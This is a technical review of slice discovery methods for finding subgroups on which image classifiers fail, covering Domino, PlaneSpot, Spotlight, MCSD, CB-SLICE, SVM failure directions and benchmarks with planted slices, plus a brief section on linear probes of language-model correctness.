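### Setting gamma and the number of components

A small example shows what $\gamma$ does. Suppose there are two components with equal shares. An example's embedding has a likelihood of 0.6 under the first and 0.4 under the second, but its label and prediction together have a probability of 0.1 under the first and 0.5 under the second. At $\gamma = 0$ only the embedding counts, and the first component gets 60% of the example. At $\gamma = 1$ it gets

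$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.1}{0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.06}{0.26} \approx 23\%.$$

The example is now assigned mostly to the component whose members fail in the same way, although it looks more like the members of the other component.

Eyuboglu and colleagues set $\gamma = 10$. In the toy case this would leave the first component with less than a millionth of the example. Such a large value makes more sense for a real embedding, which has many coordinates, because small differences in fit multiply. If each of 128 coordinates fits the first component just 10% better, the whole embedding fits it better by a factor of $1.1^{128}$, or about 200,000. A factor of 5 in favour of the second component is negligible by comparison, but $5^{10}$, nearly 10 million, outweighs it. A sensible $\gamma$ therefore depends on the length of the embedding, and a value that works at 128 coordinates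 is probably too high at 20.

When $\gamma$ is too low, Domino returns groups that a person can easily recognise but on which the model performs well. When it is too high, the members of a slice have little in common beyond the type of error. In the limit, the components only reproduce the confusion matrix, which can be computed without a mixture model. For slices caused by a spurious correlation, though, the plain confusion matrix sometimes beat Domino's mixture. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise lowering $\gamma$ if the slices look incoherent and raising it if the model is accurate on them. Users cannot choose $\gamma$ by maximising the likelihood, because probabilities of labels and predictions never exceed 1. Raising them to a higher power can only reduce the likelihood, so the best-fitting $\gamma$ would always be zero.

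The number of components involves a similar trade-off. Too few components hide a rare failure in a large cluster of examples that the model handles well, while too many split one failure across several components, each with too few examples to judge. At the default of 25, a validation set of 1,000 images averages only 40 per component.

### PlaneSpot's two-dimensional map

Another way to keep errors from getting lost among hundreds of coordinates is to use fewer coordinates. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) introduced PlaneSpot, which reduces each image's representation to a point on a two-dimensional map. PlaneSpot adds the model's confidence in its prediction as a third coordinate, so that one of the three describes the model's behaviour, and then fits a Gaussian mixture to the result.

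A two-dimensional map of a space with several hundred dimensions is very crude. It cannot preserve all the distances between points, so unrelated groups may overlap. If two groups overlap and the model is equally confident about both, no choice of cluster number will separate them. Confidence is also an imperfect substitute for error, because a model can be confident in a wrong answer.

The user has to choose how to draw the map and how many clusters to fit, and *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* lists such settings among the factors that affect how well these methods perform. PlaneSpot did badly in the tests in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*. Among comments labelled non-toxic, the model was more accurate on PlaneSpot's candidate error slice (96.5%) than on the whole group (90.9%). The developers of a competing method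 ran these tests, so they may not have used the best settings for PlaneSpot.

### Searching for one bad region

An auditor looking for failures has little use for clusters of correct answers. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, skip them and search the model's final hidden layer for one region where the average loss is as high as possible. The region is a ball with centre $\mu$ and a width controlled by $\tau$. Example $i$, with representation $x_i$, gets the weight

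$$k_i = \max\big(1 - \tau \lVert x_i - \mu \rVert^2,\; 0\big),$$

which is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 at the edge. With $\ell_i$ for the loss, the search solves

$$\max_{\mu,\,\tau}\; \frac{\sum_i k_i\, \ell_i}{\sum_i k_i} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i k_i \ge S.$$

Without the minimum size $S$, the ball would shrink around the single worst example, because a weighted average can never exceed the largest value in it. The optimiser starts with a ball that covers the whole dataset, then gradually relaxes a penalty on small balls as the ball moves and narrows.

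To find another region, Spotlight multiplies each example's loss by $1 - k_i / \max_j k_j$, where $k_i$ is the example's weight in the first search, and searches again. An example with the maximum weight is now treated as having no loss, and one with half that weight keeps half its loss.

d'Eon and colleagues applied this to a network that predicts perceived gender from photographs of faces. Separate spotlights settled on faces in profile, young children, shadowed or obscured faces, dark-skinned faces in poor light, and Asian faces. For a sentiment model trained on English text, the first spotlight picked out Amazon reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently called negative. Sorting the reviews by loss would have been much less useful, because almost all the reviews with the very highest losses had wrong labels. Isolated labelling mistakes can have enormous losses, but a region has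 to contain many high losses close together to win the search.

The results were less convincing on chest X-rays. The spotlights found images with very high contrast and images with the letter R at the side, but both were also easy to spot among the highest-loss images. d'Eon and colleagues say they lacked the radiological expertise to recognise anything subtler.

D'Eon and colleagues also compared the first spotlight with the worst cluster from a plain Gaussian mixture of 20 or 50 components. The spotlight had the higher average loss on three of four datasets. On the Amazon reviews, two clusters had higher losses but contained fewer examples. Plain clustering tended to split a high-loss region between several clusters. The comparison shows only that Spotlight's optimiser works, because Spotlight maximises average loss directly and they measured that loss on the same examples they had searched.

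The user's main decision is the spotlight's size. After trying values from 0.1% to 10% of the data, d'Eon and colleagues found that the smallest spotlights were too selective to show a common theme and the largest were too inclusive. They settled on 2% for images and 5% for other data. A failure that affects 0.3% of the images can fill at most 15% of a 2% spotlight, so an auditor could easily overlook it. Spotlight also uses only the loss, which doesn't distinguish false positives from false negatives, so one region can contain both.

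### Regions of any shape

A ball is a poor fit for a subgroup that forms a curved or elongated region. MCSD, the method of *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, replaces the ball with a graph of neighbours. It links each example to the $k$ examples with the closest embeddings, usually CLIP embeddings with $k = 10$, and sets $q_{ij} = 1$ if $j$ is one of the neighbours of $i$ and 0 otherwise. For a slice $\hat{S}$, compactness is

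$$\text{MC}(\hat{S}) = \frac{1}{|\hat{S}|} \sum_{i,\,j \in \hat{S}} q_{ij}.$$

With $k = 10$, this is the average number of a slice member's ten nearest neighbours that are also in the slice. It ranges from 0 for scattered points to 10 when every member's ten nearest neighbours are all in the slice.

MCSD gives each example a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and chooses the weights that solve

$$\max_{w}\; \sum_i w_i\, \ell_i + \lambda \sum_{i,\,j} w_i w_j\, q_{ij} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i w_i \le \alpha n.$$

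The slice consists of the $\alpha n$ examples with the highest weights. At $\lambda = 1$, an isolated error with a loss of 3 and no links to the slice adds 3 to the total. A correctly classified image with a loss of 0.1 and eight links to members of the slice adds 8.1, so it is chosen over the isolated error. This is useful up to a point, because an auditor needs the model's successes as well as its errors to measure how often it fails in a group.

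The objective also favours slices that have few links to the rest of the data, although it has no separate term for this. Every example has exactly $k$ outgoing links, so the links that stay inside a slice of fixed size $\alpha n$ and the links that leave it always add up to $k\alpha n$, and so rewarding the links that stay inside is equivalent to penalising those that leave.

MCSD's developers tested it on 886 benchmark tasks with slices that experimenters had planted on purpose. Of the ten examples that MCSD placed most confidently in its slice, 47% to 61% belonged to the planted slice, depending on its type. That was about 9 to 11 points better than the runner-up, Domino. The developers also ran MCSD on ordinary models. Among blond people in CelebA, the model was 76.4% accurate overall but 33.8% accurate on MCSD's slice, and a random sample from the slice showed only men. Spotlight's slice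 had a lower accuracy, 26.3%, but was less compact (5.71, compared with 8.09 for MCSD's). Among healthy patients in CheXpert, accuracy was 91.0% overall and 63.3% on MCSD's slice, where the sampled images were all left lateral views. In driving scenes, the sampled images of poorly detected pedestrians and traffic lights were all taken at night. Domino and PlaneSpot could not be run on the driving scenes because they apply only to classification, whereas MCSD and Spotlight need only a loss.

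MCSD's high compactness scores are weak evidence in its favour, because it optimises compactness. The planted slices are a fairer test, and so is an experiment on whether the slices help improve the model. Adding images like those in the slices to the training data raised worst-group accuracy from 37.8% to 59.8% on CelebA and from 40.3% to 70.1% on CheXpert. Adding the same number of random images raised it only to 42.4% and 50.0%. But the developers picked most of the new images using recorded labels for sex and camera view, which nobody would have for a truly hidden subgroup.

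The table shows how the two main settings affect the slice of blond people in CelebA. The developers chose $\lambda = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, and each other row changes one of these values.

| Setting | Accuracy on the slice | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0$ | 27.8% | 2.94 |
| $\lambda = 0.8$ | 18.1% | 3.71 |
| $\lambda = 2$, $\alpha = 0.05$ | 33.8% | 8.09 |
| $\lambda = 3$ | 45.1% | 7.99 |
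| $\alpha = 0.005$ | 46.2% | 1.00 |
| $\alpha = 0.3$ | 67.7% | 7.54 |

A low $\lambda$ gives a scattered set of errors, as a high $\gamma$ does in Domino. Raising $\lambda$ from 2 to 3 added more correct answers to the slice without making it more compact. At $\alpha = 0.3$, the slice covers nearly a third of the blond people, and its accuracy approaches the average. At $\alpha = 0.005$, it has only about 15 of the 3,056 validation images, so its measured accuracy is very unreliable.

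MCSD's developers choose $\lambda$ without slice labels. For each candidate value, they search one half of the validation data for a slice and apply the resulting slicing function to the other half. They keep the value that gives the most compact slice on that second half, provided that accuracy on the slice is at least 15 points below average. An auditor could tune Domino's $\gamma$ similarly. The developers set $\alpha$ by rule of thumb, at 5% for validation sets under 5,000 examples and 1% for larger ones. MCSD is slower than competing methods, taking 171 seconds on 16,811 images compared with Domino's 26, but this hardly matters for an audit.

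### Clustering mistaken concepts

*CB-SLICE*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, drops general embeddings and requires a concept bottleneck model. In these models, a concept encoder estimates the probability of concepts such as "black bill" or "lake", and a label predictor receives only those estimates. Every misclassification must therefore come from a wrong concept or from a wrong conclusion about correct ones.

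The method takes only the misclassified validation examples and first looks for the concepts most likely to be responsible. For each concept $i$ it sets the value to absent and then to present, and measures how much the class probabilities change:

$$T_i = (1 - \hat{c}_i)\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\hat{y}_{c_i = 0} \,\Vert\, \hat{y}\big) + \hat{c}_i\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\hat{y}_{c_i = 1} \,\Vert\, \hat{y}\big)$$

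Here $\hat{c}_i$ is the estimated probability that the concept is present, $\hat{y}$ is the original list of class probabilities, and $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one such list is from another. The method averages the score over the errors in each class and keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts per class. In an ablation on Waterbirds, slices built from this subset were clearly better than those built from the full list of concepts.

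However, the score can rank a concept low even if correcting it would repair the prediction, because the encoder may assign a probability near 100% to the wrong value. The label predictor in these experiments receives each concept as a plain yes or no, so setting a concept to its current value changes nothing. Only switching it to the opposite value contributes to the score, and the effect of the switch is weighted by the probability the encoder gave to that opposite value. The weight is 40% if the encoder gave the current value a probability of 60%, but 1% if it gave 99%.

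Next comes the clustering. The method converts each remaining concept probability to a logit, $\log\big(\hat{c}/(1-\hat{c})\big)$, which spreads out values near 0 and 1: probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 become 0, 2.2 and 4.6. It fits a Gaussian mixture to the logits and trains two small classifiers along with it. Both receive only an example's probabilities of belonging to each slice. One has to predict the example's true concepts and the other its predicted concepts. The method minimises

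$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GMM}} + \lambda\,\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{true}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}\big),$$

where the first term is the misfit of the mixture and the other two are the losses of the classifiers. Examples with the same true concepts and the same mistaken ones tend to end up together. The weight $\lambda$ has a role like that of $\gamma$ in Domino, and the developers used values from 5 to 40.

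A ranking then puts the slices most worth reading first. Misprediction coherence, $\text{MC}_j$, is 1 if the model gives every member of slice $j$ the same wrong class and 0 if the wrong classes are evenly mixed. Semantic compactness, $\text{SC}_j$, is the average cosine similarity between the members' logits and their centre. The score is

$$\text{SI}_j = \big(1 - e^{-N_j/\tau}\big) \cdot \frac{1}{2}\Big(\text{MC}_j + \frac{1 + \text{SC}_j}{2}\Big),$$

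where $N_j$ is the effective size of the slice and $\tau$ controls the penalty for small ones. A slice with $\text{MC} = 1$, $\text{SC} = 0.6$ and $N = \tau$ scores $0.63 \times 0.9 \approx 0.57$.

This score does not measure how often the model fails. Each slice contains only errors, so the model's accuracy on it is zero by construction. An auditor still has to find the correctly classified examples that share the slice's concepts before saying that the model does worse on examples with those concepts than on others.

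Clustering errors this way gives a more specific diagnosis. In a task called MNIST-Sum, the model is given two handwritten digits from 0 to 3 and predicts their sum. In one slice, the encoder read a 3 on the right as a 2, so the model predicted 5 instead of 6. In another, the encoder recognised both 2s in the pair (2, 2), but the model still got the sum wrong because only 25 of the 3,775 training examples contained that pair. The first problem calls for more varied images of the digit 3 and the second for more examples of the pair, but a list of similar-looking errors would not separate the two.

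### What the benchmark comparison shows

The developers compared the methods on four datasets with known error slices. The table gives two numbers for each method, both for concept models whose two parts were trained together. For each known slice, both numbers describe the best-matching slice that the method found. The first is precision among that slice's ten most typical members, meaning the share that belong to the known slice, and the second is the same share among all its members. The CelebA label here is sex, and MetaShift consists of cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors.

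| Dataset | k-means | Spotlight | Domino | *CB-SLICE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.09 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.04 | 0.62 / 0.24 | 0.83 / 0.76 |
| CelebA | 0.12 / 0.13 | 0.10 / 0.09 | 0.64 / 0.53 | 0.84 / 0.66 |
| MetaShift | 0.15 / 0.16 | 0.13 / 0.11 | 0.86 / 0.40 | 0.91 / 0.86 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.08 / 0.07 | 0.05 / 0.01 | 0.41 / 0.02 | 1.00 / 0.95 |

The only near-tie with another method was on MetaShift, where GEORGE, Sohoni and colleagues' clustering method, reached a precision of 0.83, compared with 0.82, when the two parts of the model were trained one after the other.

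The group sizes and accuracies on Waterbirds let us estimate how much of the lead comes from clustering only errors. The two known error slices make up 5% of the validation images but about 48% of the errors. Ten images drawn at random from the errors would have an average precision of 0.24 over the two slices, compared with 0.03 for ten drawn from all the images. The score of 0.83 is far above 0.24, so the concepts do contribute, but Spotlight and k-means had a much harder task because they had to find the slices among all the images.

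The number of slices also differed. The developers chose it for Domino, Spotlight and k-means using the silhouette score, which is highest when clusters are tight and well separated and does not take errors into account. On Waterbirds, this gave Domino four slices and Spotlight two or three, while their own method used ten. One of the known error slices in that dataset contains 44 of the 3,696 validation images. Domino's pair of 0.62 and 0.24 is what one would expect from slices that are too large, with the right examples at the centre and mostly unrelated ones around them. The silhouette score alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing the number of slices in an audit.

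The developers suggest increasing the number of slices in their method until the loss and the accuracy of the two small classifiers level off. On MNIST-Sum, these leveled off at roughly five to ten slices, as did the match with the known slices. The rule needs no slice labels, but the developers demonstrated it only on MNIST-Sum, and in their final comparison on that dataset they used 15 slices for one of the two models.

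The larger restriction is that the method needs a label for every concept in every training image, and the concepts must include whatever defines the failure. On Waterbirds, the developers used 112 attributes of the birds and added four for the background. On MNIST-Sum, they added "red" because most examples of the pair (1, 1) were red and the model failed on those that weren't. In all four datasets, the attribute behind a known error slice was already on the list of concepts. The benchmark shows that the method can pick the concepts behind a failure out of a long list, but it doesn't test whether the method can find a subgroup that nobody thought to label.

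Someone auditing an ordinary network would also have to train a concept model first, and the two may fail differently. On Waterbirds, an ordinary network was right on 75.0% of the water birds on land, while the two concept models were right on 63.6% and 47.7%. On outdoor cats in MetaShift, the figures were 68.0%, 38.0% and 56.0%. A slice found with the concept model is a reasonable lead, but the auditor would still have to test the original network on that slice to see whether it has the same weakness.

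## Finding a direction that separates errors from correct answers

Anyone who clusters errors has to choose how many clusters to use and how much weight to give the errors. Jain and colleagues avoid both choices by drawing one flat boundary through the embeddings of each class to separate the model's correct answers from its errors. The failure direction is perpendicular to that boundary and points towards the errors.

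### Fitting the boundary and scoring an image

The method uses a held-out validation set and CLIP embeddings of its images. Within one class, each image gets a new label $c_i$, which is +1 if the model classified it correctly and −1 if it did not. A linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for the flat boundary with the widest gap between two sets of points, then learns to predict $c_i$ from the embedding $x_i$:

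$$\min_{w,\,b}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C \sum_i \max\big(0,\; 1 - c_i (w \cdot x_i + b)\big)$$

The vector $w$ is perpendicular to the boundary and $b$ shifts it. A small $\lVert w \rVert$ means a wide gap, and the sum penalises points that fall inside the gap or on the wrong side. The constant $C$ balances the two, and Jain and colleagues choose it by cross-validation. The score of an image is its decision value,

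$$h(x) = w \cdot x + b,$$

which is proportional to its distance from the boundary. A negative value flags the image as a likely error, so the failure direction is $-w$. Because each class has its own SVM, scoring an image requires its true label.

Errors are usually much rarer than correct answers, so an SVM that labeled every image as correct would have a low penalty. Jain and colleagues therefore give errors more weight. If the model gets 10% of the images in a class wrong, each error counts nine times as much as a correct answer. As a result, the SVM may flag far more images than the model gets wrong.

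### Measuring the strength of the pattern

The SVM always produces a boundary, even if the errors have nothing in common. To check for a real pattern, Jain and colleagues measure how well the SVM predicts errors on validation images it wasn't trained on. They use balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of errors it flags and the percentage of correct answers it leaves unflagged, so guessing gives 50%.

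They trained models on versions of CelebA with progressively stronger links between age and gender, and the cross-validation score rose as the link strengthened. On CIFAR-100, the score rose as they removed more of one subclass from the training data. When they removed the same amount from each broad class, classes with higher scores also tended to have more of their errors in the reduced subclass.

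The score is better for ranking classes than for judging one class alone. In the main CelebA experiment, the model was right on 54.2% of old women and 90.4% of old men. With equal numbers of both, an SVM that flagged every woman and no man would catch 83% of the errors and leave 63% of the correct answers unflagged. It would score only 73%, even though it had found the weak group exactly. Scores are also noisy when errors are few. The score for a class with 1,000 validation images and 70 errors has a standard error of about 3 points, so some of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would look suspicious by chance.

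### Turning the direction into words

The images with the lowest decision values show what the direction has picked up. Since CLIP embeds text in the same space, captions can have scores too. Jain and colleagues start from a reference caption with embedding $r$, such as "a photo of a person", and a list of more specific captions. For a candidate with embedding $c$, they compute

$$d_c = \frac{c - r}{\lVert c - r \rVert}$$

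and choose the caption with the most negative $h(d_c)$. The subtraction leaves only what the extra words add. (Their appendix writes the choice as a maximum, which under their own sign convention would return the easiest caption.)

Subtracting one caption from another probably also helps because it cancels the offset between text and images in CLIP's space. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) describes how CLIP puts the two in largely separate regions, and an SVM fitted only on images has no sensible way to handle that offset. The paper also warns that small changes in wording can move a caption across a decision boundary without changing its meaning, so an auditor should try several phrasings.

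For CelebA, the candidate captions were 297 combinations of an adjective, a noun and a facial attribute. The top caption for hard faces in the "old" class was "a photo of a young woman who has an oval face", and for the "young" class it was "a photo of a man who has no beard". Domino's captions also indicated gender but were stranger, and one named the actress Carole Lombard.

However, the list included "man" and "woman". Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023) argue in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* that a fixed vocabulary restricts the search to biases someone already suspects. They run a captioning model on the misclassified images and extract recurring keywords, such as "bamboo" for misclassified water birds. In their comparison on CelebA hair colour and Waterbirds, keywords also identified members of the weak groups better than SVM scores did.

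A diffusion model that generates images from CLIP embeddings can visualize the direction without captions describing it. Jain and colleagues rotated the reference caption's embedding slightly towards $-w$ or $w$ and generated images from the result. For cats, the hard direction produced white cats on grass. Across the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the classifier did worst on the images from the hard direction and best on those from the easy one.

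### Tests with known weak groups

In the main CelebA test, old women and young men made up 33% of the images but 89% of those the SVMs flagged. The accuracies of the four groups imply that these two accounted for about 71% of the model's errors, a smaller share than they had of the flagged images. This is possible because a linear boundary cannot separate every error from every correct answer. It flags some old women whom the model classified correctly and misses some old men whom the model misclassified. This helps an auditor who wants to know what the errors have in common.

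The 89% comes from the validation set balanced by age and gender, the more favourable of the two. On the unbalanced set, the SVMs were trained on 810 faces from each hard group instead of 1,795. They still ranked the hard groups ahead of the rest more consistently than the model's confidence did, but Jain and colleagues only plot these results and give no figure comparable to the 89%. Jain and colleagues also tried CelebA without strengthening the correlation. Women made up 39.5% of the old faces but 55.0% of the errors on old faces, and men made up 31.6% of the young faces but 57.1% of the errors on young faces. The SVMs also detected this weaker pattern more clearly than confidence did.

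Jain and colleagues used CIFAR-100 to test whether the method identifies rare subclasses. In each of the 20 broad classes, they removed 75% of one subclass from the training data, such as the beavers from the aquatic mammals. The candidate captions were the names of the five subclasses. The reduced subclass had the top-ranked hard caption in 80% of the broad classes and one of the top two in 95%, compared with 20% and 40% by chance.

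Two choices made this easier than a real search. Only the training set was short of beavers, so the SVM had plenty of examples to learn from. They also always removed examples from the subclass on which an earlier model had done worst, so some of these captions might have ranked first even if nothing had been removed.

### Datasets with no recorded groups

On CIFAR-10, the hard captions included descriptions of white cats on grass and black dogs, while the easy ones included brown cats indoors. CIFAR-10 has no labels for these groups, so Jain and colleagues ranked the test images of each class by their CLIP similarity to the chosen caption and measured accuracy on the closest images. Accuracy was lower on the images closest to the hard captions than on those closest to the easy ones. The same held on ImageNet, where the directions reflected the coat colour of red wolves and whether a person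 was holding the tench.

The ImageNet captions came from the errors of a ResNet-18, but they separated hard images from easy ones for a larger ResNet-50 and a vision transformer almost as well as captions fitted to those models did. Much of the pattern seems to come from the photographs or the training data, so replacing one network with another probably won't remove these weaknesses.

The CXR-14 chest X-ray dataset records the direction in which each image was taken, so the SVM's results can be checked against it. Most images were taken from back to front with the patient standing. About a third were taken from front to back, which usually gives a less clear image but is an option for patients too ill to stand. Among patients without an effusion (fluid around the lung), front-to-back images made up 38.2% of the total, 55.4% of the model's errors and 59.8% of the images the SVM flagged. With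 an overall error rate of 12.6%, these shares imply false alarms on about 18% of the front-to-back images and 9% of the others.

The SVM flagged 44% of the front-to-back images and 18% of the rest, so the direction partly overlaps with patient position. The most extreme images were blurry and dim, so the direction may also partly reflect image quality. For lung masses, the front-to-back images were instead hard among patients who did have the condition. The model may treat the position as evidence for an effusion and against a mass.

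### Repairing the model

On CelebA, Jain and colleagues doubled the weight of every training image that the SVMs flagged and retrained the model. For comparison, they used the recorded labels to double the weight of every image of an old woman or a young man.

| Group | Original accuracy | Flagged images doubled | True hard groups doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young men | 56.8% | 59.0% | 60.0% |
| Old women | 54.2% | 56.8% | 56.9% |
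| Young women | 91.5% | 90.3% | 89.6% |
| Old men | 90.4% | 90.1% | 87.2% |
| All | 79.5% | 79.6% | 79.7% |

The repair based on the SVMs worked nearly as well as the one based on the recorded labels, but neither helped much. Both left a gap of at least 29 points within each age class. The original model already fitted its training images almost perfectly, which probably explains why doubling their weight changed so little.

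A more direct remedy is to add new images, which Jain and colleagues tested on CIFAR-100 by adding 100 images per broad class from a separate pool. Overall accuracy rose from 69.6% to 71.2% with random images, 71.6% with the images the model was least confident about, and 72.0% with those that had the lowest SVM scores. Selecting by SVM score also produced the largest gain on the thinned subclasses. However, the pool contained those subclasses in normal numbers. If new data come from the same skewed source as the training data, there may be few suitable images to add.

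For CIFAR-10, Jain and colleagues generated images instead, using Stable Diffusion to make 100 pictures per class from that class's hard caption. They then retrained the last layer of the classifier. Accuracy on the test images closest to the hard captions rose more than it did with pictures generated from the plain reference caption. Overall accuracy fell from 79.1% to 77.8% with the hard-caption pictures and to 78.4% with the plain ones. They don't expect reweighting or extra data to help when the direction captures random noise in the images, because noisy images are inherently hard to classify.

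### When one class fails in two ways

Each class gets only one direction, and a class can have several weaknesses. Suppose the embeddings of cat photographs have two coordinates, the first for darkness and the second for how much of the cat is hidden. The model is right on ordinary photographs at (0, 0). It fails on night photographs at (2, 0) and on half-hidden cats at (0, 2). The widest-gap boundary has $w = (-1, -1)$ and $b = 1$, which gives

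$$h(0,0) = 1, \qquad h(2,0) = -1, \qquad h(0,2) = -1.$$

The SVM flags every error and its balanced accuracy is 100%. But the two kinds of failure have the same score, so they are mixed together in the ranking, and the output doesn't show that there are two. The caption is more misleading, because it combines them. If we leave out $b$, which is the same for every caption, "at night" points along (1, 0) and "behind a bush" points along (0, 1), and each scores −1. "At night behind a bush" points along (0.71, 0.71) and scores −1.41, so it is the caption chosen, though the validation set may not contain any such photographs.

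Now replace the half-hidden cats with white cats in snow, at (−2, 0), and let night photographs supply 75% of the errors and snow 25%. The failures are on opposite sides of the ordinary photographs, and no line can put both on the same side without including the ordinary ones. With a large $C$, the SVM settles on $w = (-1, 0)$ and $b = 1$:

$$h(2,0) = -1, \qquad h(0,0) = 1, \qquad h(-2,0) = 3.$$

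It catches all the night photographs and none of the snow photographs, yet its balanced accuracy is 87.5%. The model gets every snow photograph wrong, but these photographs have the highest score and so rank as the easiest cats in the dataset. If the auditor used this ranking to choose new training images, snow photographs would be chosen last.

An auditor could remove the errors that the first SVM caught and fit a second SVM, much as Spotlight searches again after finding a region. The second SVM would find the snow photographs, but this wouldn't separate the night photographs from the half-hidden cats, because the first SVM catches both groups together.

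Jain and colleagues acknowledge the limit and leave it to future work. Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues (2023) measured it in *FACTS*, mainly on NICO++, a set of photographs with six classes and six contexts such as grass, water and dim light. They selected images so that each context appeared mostly with one class, which left every class with five unusual contexts, and so five slices to find. The score is the average share of the top ten images that belong to the right slice. Failure directions scored 0.9 on Waterbirds and 0.7 on CelebA, both datasets where a class has at most one such slice, but 0.19 on NICO++.

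The score of 0.19 is close to the maximum. Each image belongs to at most one of the five slices, so a class with a single list of ten images can't average more than 0.2 over the slices. A score of 0.19 therefore means that about 95% of the listed images showed their class in an unusual context. The directions found hard images well but could not sort them by context. They were less accurate further down the rankings, at least for the two classes that Yenamandra and colleagues plotted.

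Their own method scored between 0.56 and 0.62 on NICO++. It trains a deliberately crude copy of the model, penalizing large weights so strongly that the copy relies mostly on the context, and then clusters each class using the copy's outputs and CLIP embeddings. Domino can also return several slices per class but scored only 0.24 to 0.27, so allowing several slices per class is not enough by itself.

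A class can also have several weaknesses that researchers did not plant. In *PRIME*, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023) labelled photographs with descriptive tags and tested combinations of them. Their classifier was right on 82.0% of foxes, but on only 47.8% of those in dry grass and 35.3% of those in a zoo with a white object in view. Across 17 classes, they found 132 combinations that each covered at least 30 images and on which accuracy fell by at least 30 percentage points. Many of these may overlap, but one direction per class could hardly represent them all.

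A direction can also capture only what CLIP encodes. According to *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), models like CLIP represent the type of object more than the defect on it in industrial inspection, so scratched parts can lie close to clean ones. If a classifier failed only on scratched parts, an SVM might find no boundary between the errors and the correct answers.

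### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on images has mostly moved away from a single direction. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) still subtracts a reference, the average embedding of a class, from each image's embedding, so that the remainder describes the surroundings more than the main object. It then clusters the remainders and has a vision-language model describe what the images in each cluster share, so a class can have several named failures. *From What to How* (2025) breaks CLIP's embedding into sparse components and checks each one for a role in confident mistakes. It lists 57 spurious correlations and 175 other failures, most of them caused by words with two meanings or by compound nouns. *FailSAE* (2026) trains a predictor to distinguish errors on familiar images, on unfamiliar images and on images altered to deceive the model. This separates causes that a single right-or-wrong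 label would merge, but someone has to define the types in advance.

Researchers have also looked for a single direction in language models that separates right answers from wrong ones. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) fitted linear classifiers to a model's activations after it had read a question but before it began to answer. A direction learned from trivia questions also predicted success on other sets of factual questions. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) uses the average displacement over 50 labelled examples, without any fitting, and reports an AUC of 0.693 for telling right answers from wrong ones.

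These directions are useful because they are general, but that also makes them poor at describing slices. A direction that works across many subjects can show that the model is likely to be wrong, but not which kinds of question it gets wrong. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that their direction also tracks when a model replies that it doesn't know, and they interpret it as a measure of confidence. Jain and colleagues got a similar result with images when they fitted the SVM to the classifier's own features.

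*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) controls for prompt length, a precaution that would also suit slice discovery. A linear classifier predicted whether a model's code would pass its tests with an AUC of 0.881, but prompt length alone gave 0.657. To test whether the classifier's direction merely reflected length, the experimenters removed the part of each hidden-state coordinate that length predicts linearly. An auditor who already knows about one slice could remove the part predicted by its defining attribute in the same way, then fit a second direction to what remains.

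## How often the methods recover planted slices

Nobody has a complete list of the groups on which a real model fails, so researchers usually cannot check a slice discovery method's output against the right answer. Instead, they plant slices by taking a dataset with detailed labels, altering the training data so that a model does badly on one labelled group, and withholding that label from the method. They then count how many of the examples the method returns belong to the group. A planted slice is coherent because it corresponds to a label that people already use.

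### Domino's 1,235 settings

Eyuboglu and colleagues built a benchmark of planted slices from CelebA, ImageNet, chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, and 12-second recordings of brain activity (EEG) in which a model has to detect seizures. For each setting, they chose a class for the model to predict and a second label to define the slice. To plant a rare slice, they removed examples of a subclass until it made up 1% to 10% of its class. To plant a correlation slice, they removed examples until the class had a correlation of 0.2 to 0.8 with another attribute, and the examples that broke this pattern became the slice. To plant a noisy-label slice, they mislabeled 1% to 30% of a subclass.

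The strength of a correlation also determines the size of its slice. If half the images belong to the class and half have the attribute, a correlation of $\alpha$ puts $(1-\alpha)/2$ of the images in the slice. That is 10% at a correlation of 0.8 and 40% at 0.2, so even images picked at random would belong to the slice 10% to 40% of the time.

Eyuboglu and colleagues then trained a new network on each altered dataset. They kept a setting only if the network's accuracy was at least 10 points lower on the slice than elsewhere, which left 1,235 settings.

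| Data | Rare | Correlation | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 177 | 520 | 287 |
| Chest X-rays | 15 | 176 | 30 |
| EEG | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Photographs account for 80% of the settings and correlation slices for 57%, so any average over the whole benchmark mostly reflects these.

They also created 1,603 settings with synthetic models, whose predictions come from a random number generator rather than a network. The generator is set to be right 40% of the time inside the slice and 75% (photographs) or 80% (medical data) outside it. The errors outside the slice are random, so there should be no other coherent error slice to find.

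The score is precision-at-10, the share of a returned slice's ten highest-ranked test examples that belong to the planted slice. Only the best-matching returned slice counts.

### Recovery by data, embedding and slice type

Domino recovered 36% of the 1,235 planted slices. According to the paper's abstract, this is 12 percentage points better than earlier methods, which implies that they recovered about 24%. The introduction, however, reports that they found the slices in no more than 23% of settings. Rounding could explain the difference.

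The choice of embedding made a large difference to Domino's scores. With the synthetic models, the average precision-at-10 on photographs was 0.57 with CLIP, about 0.48 with BiT and about 0.34 with an untrained network with random weights, which serves as a baseline. On X-rays, an embedding trained on images and radiology reports scored 0.77, compared with 0.70 for BiT. On EEG, an embedding trained with neurologists' reports scored 0.70, compared with 0.53 for one trained without text, though this comparison rests on only 30 settings.

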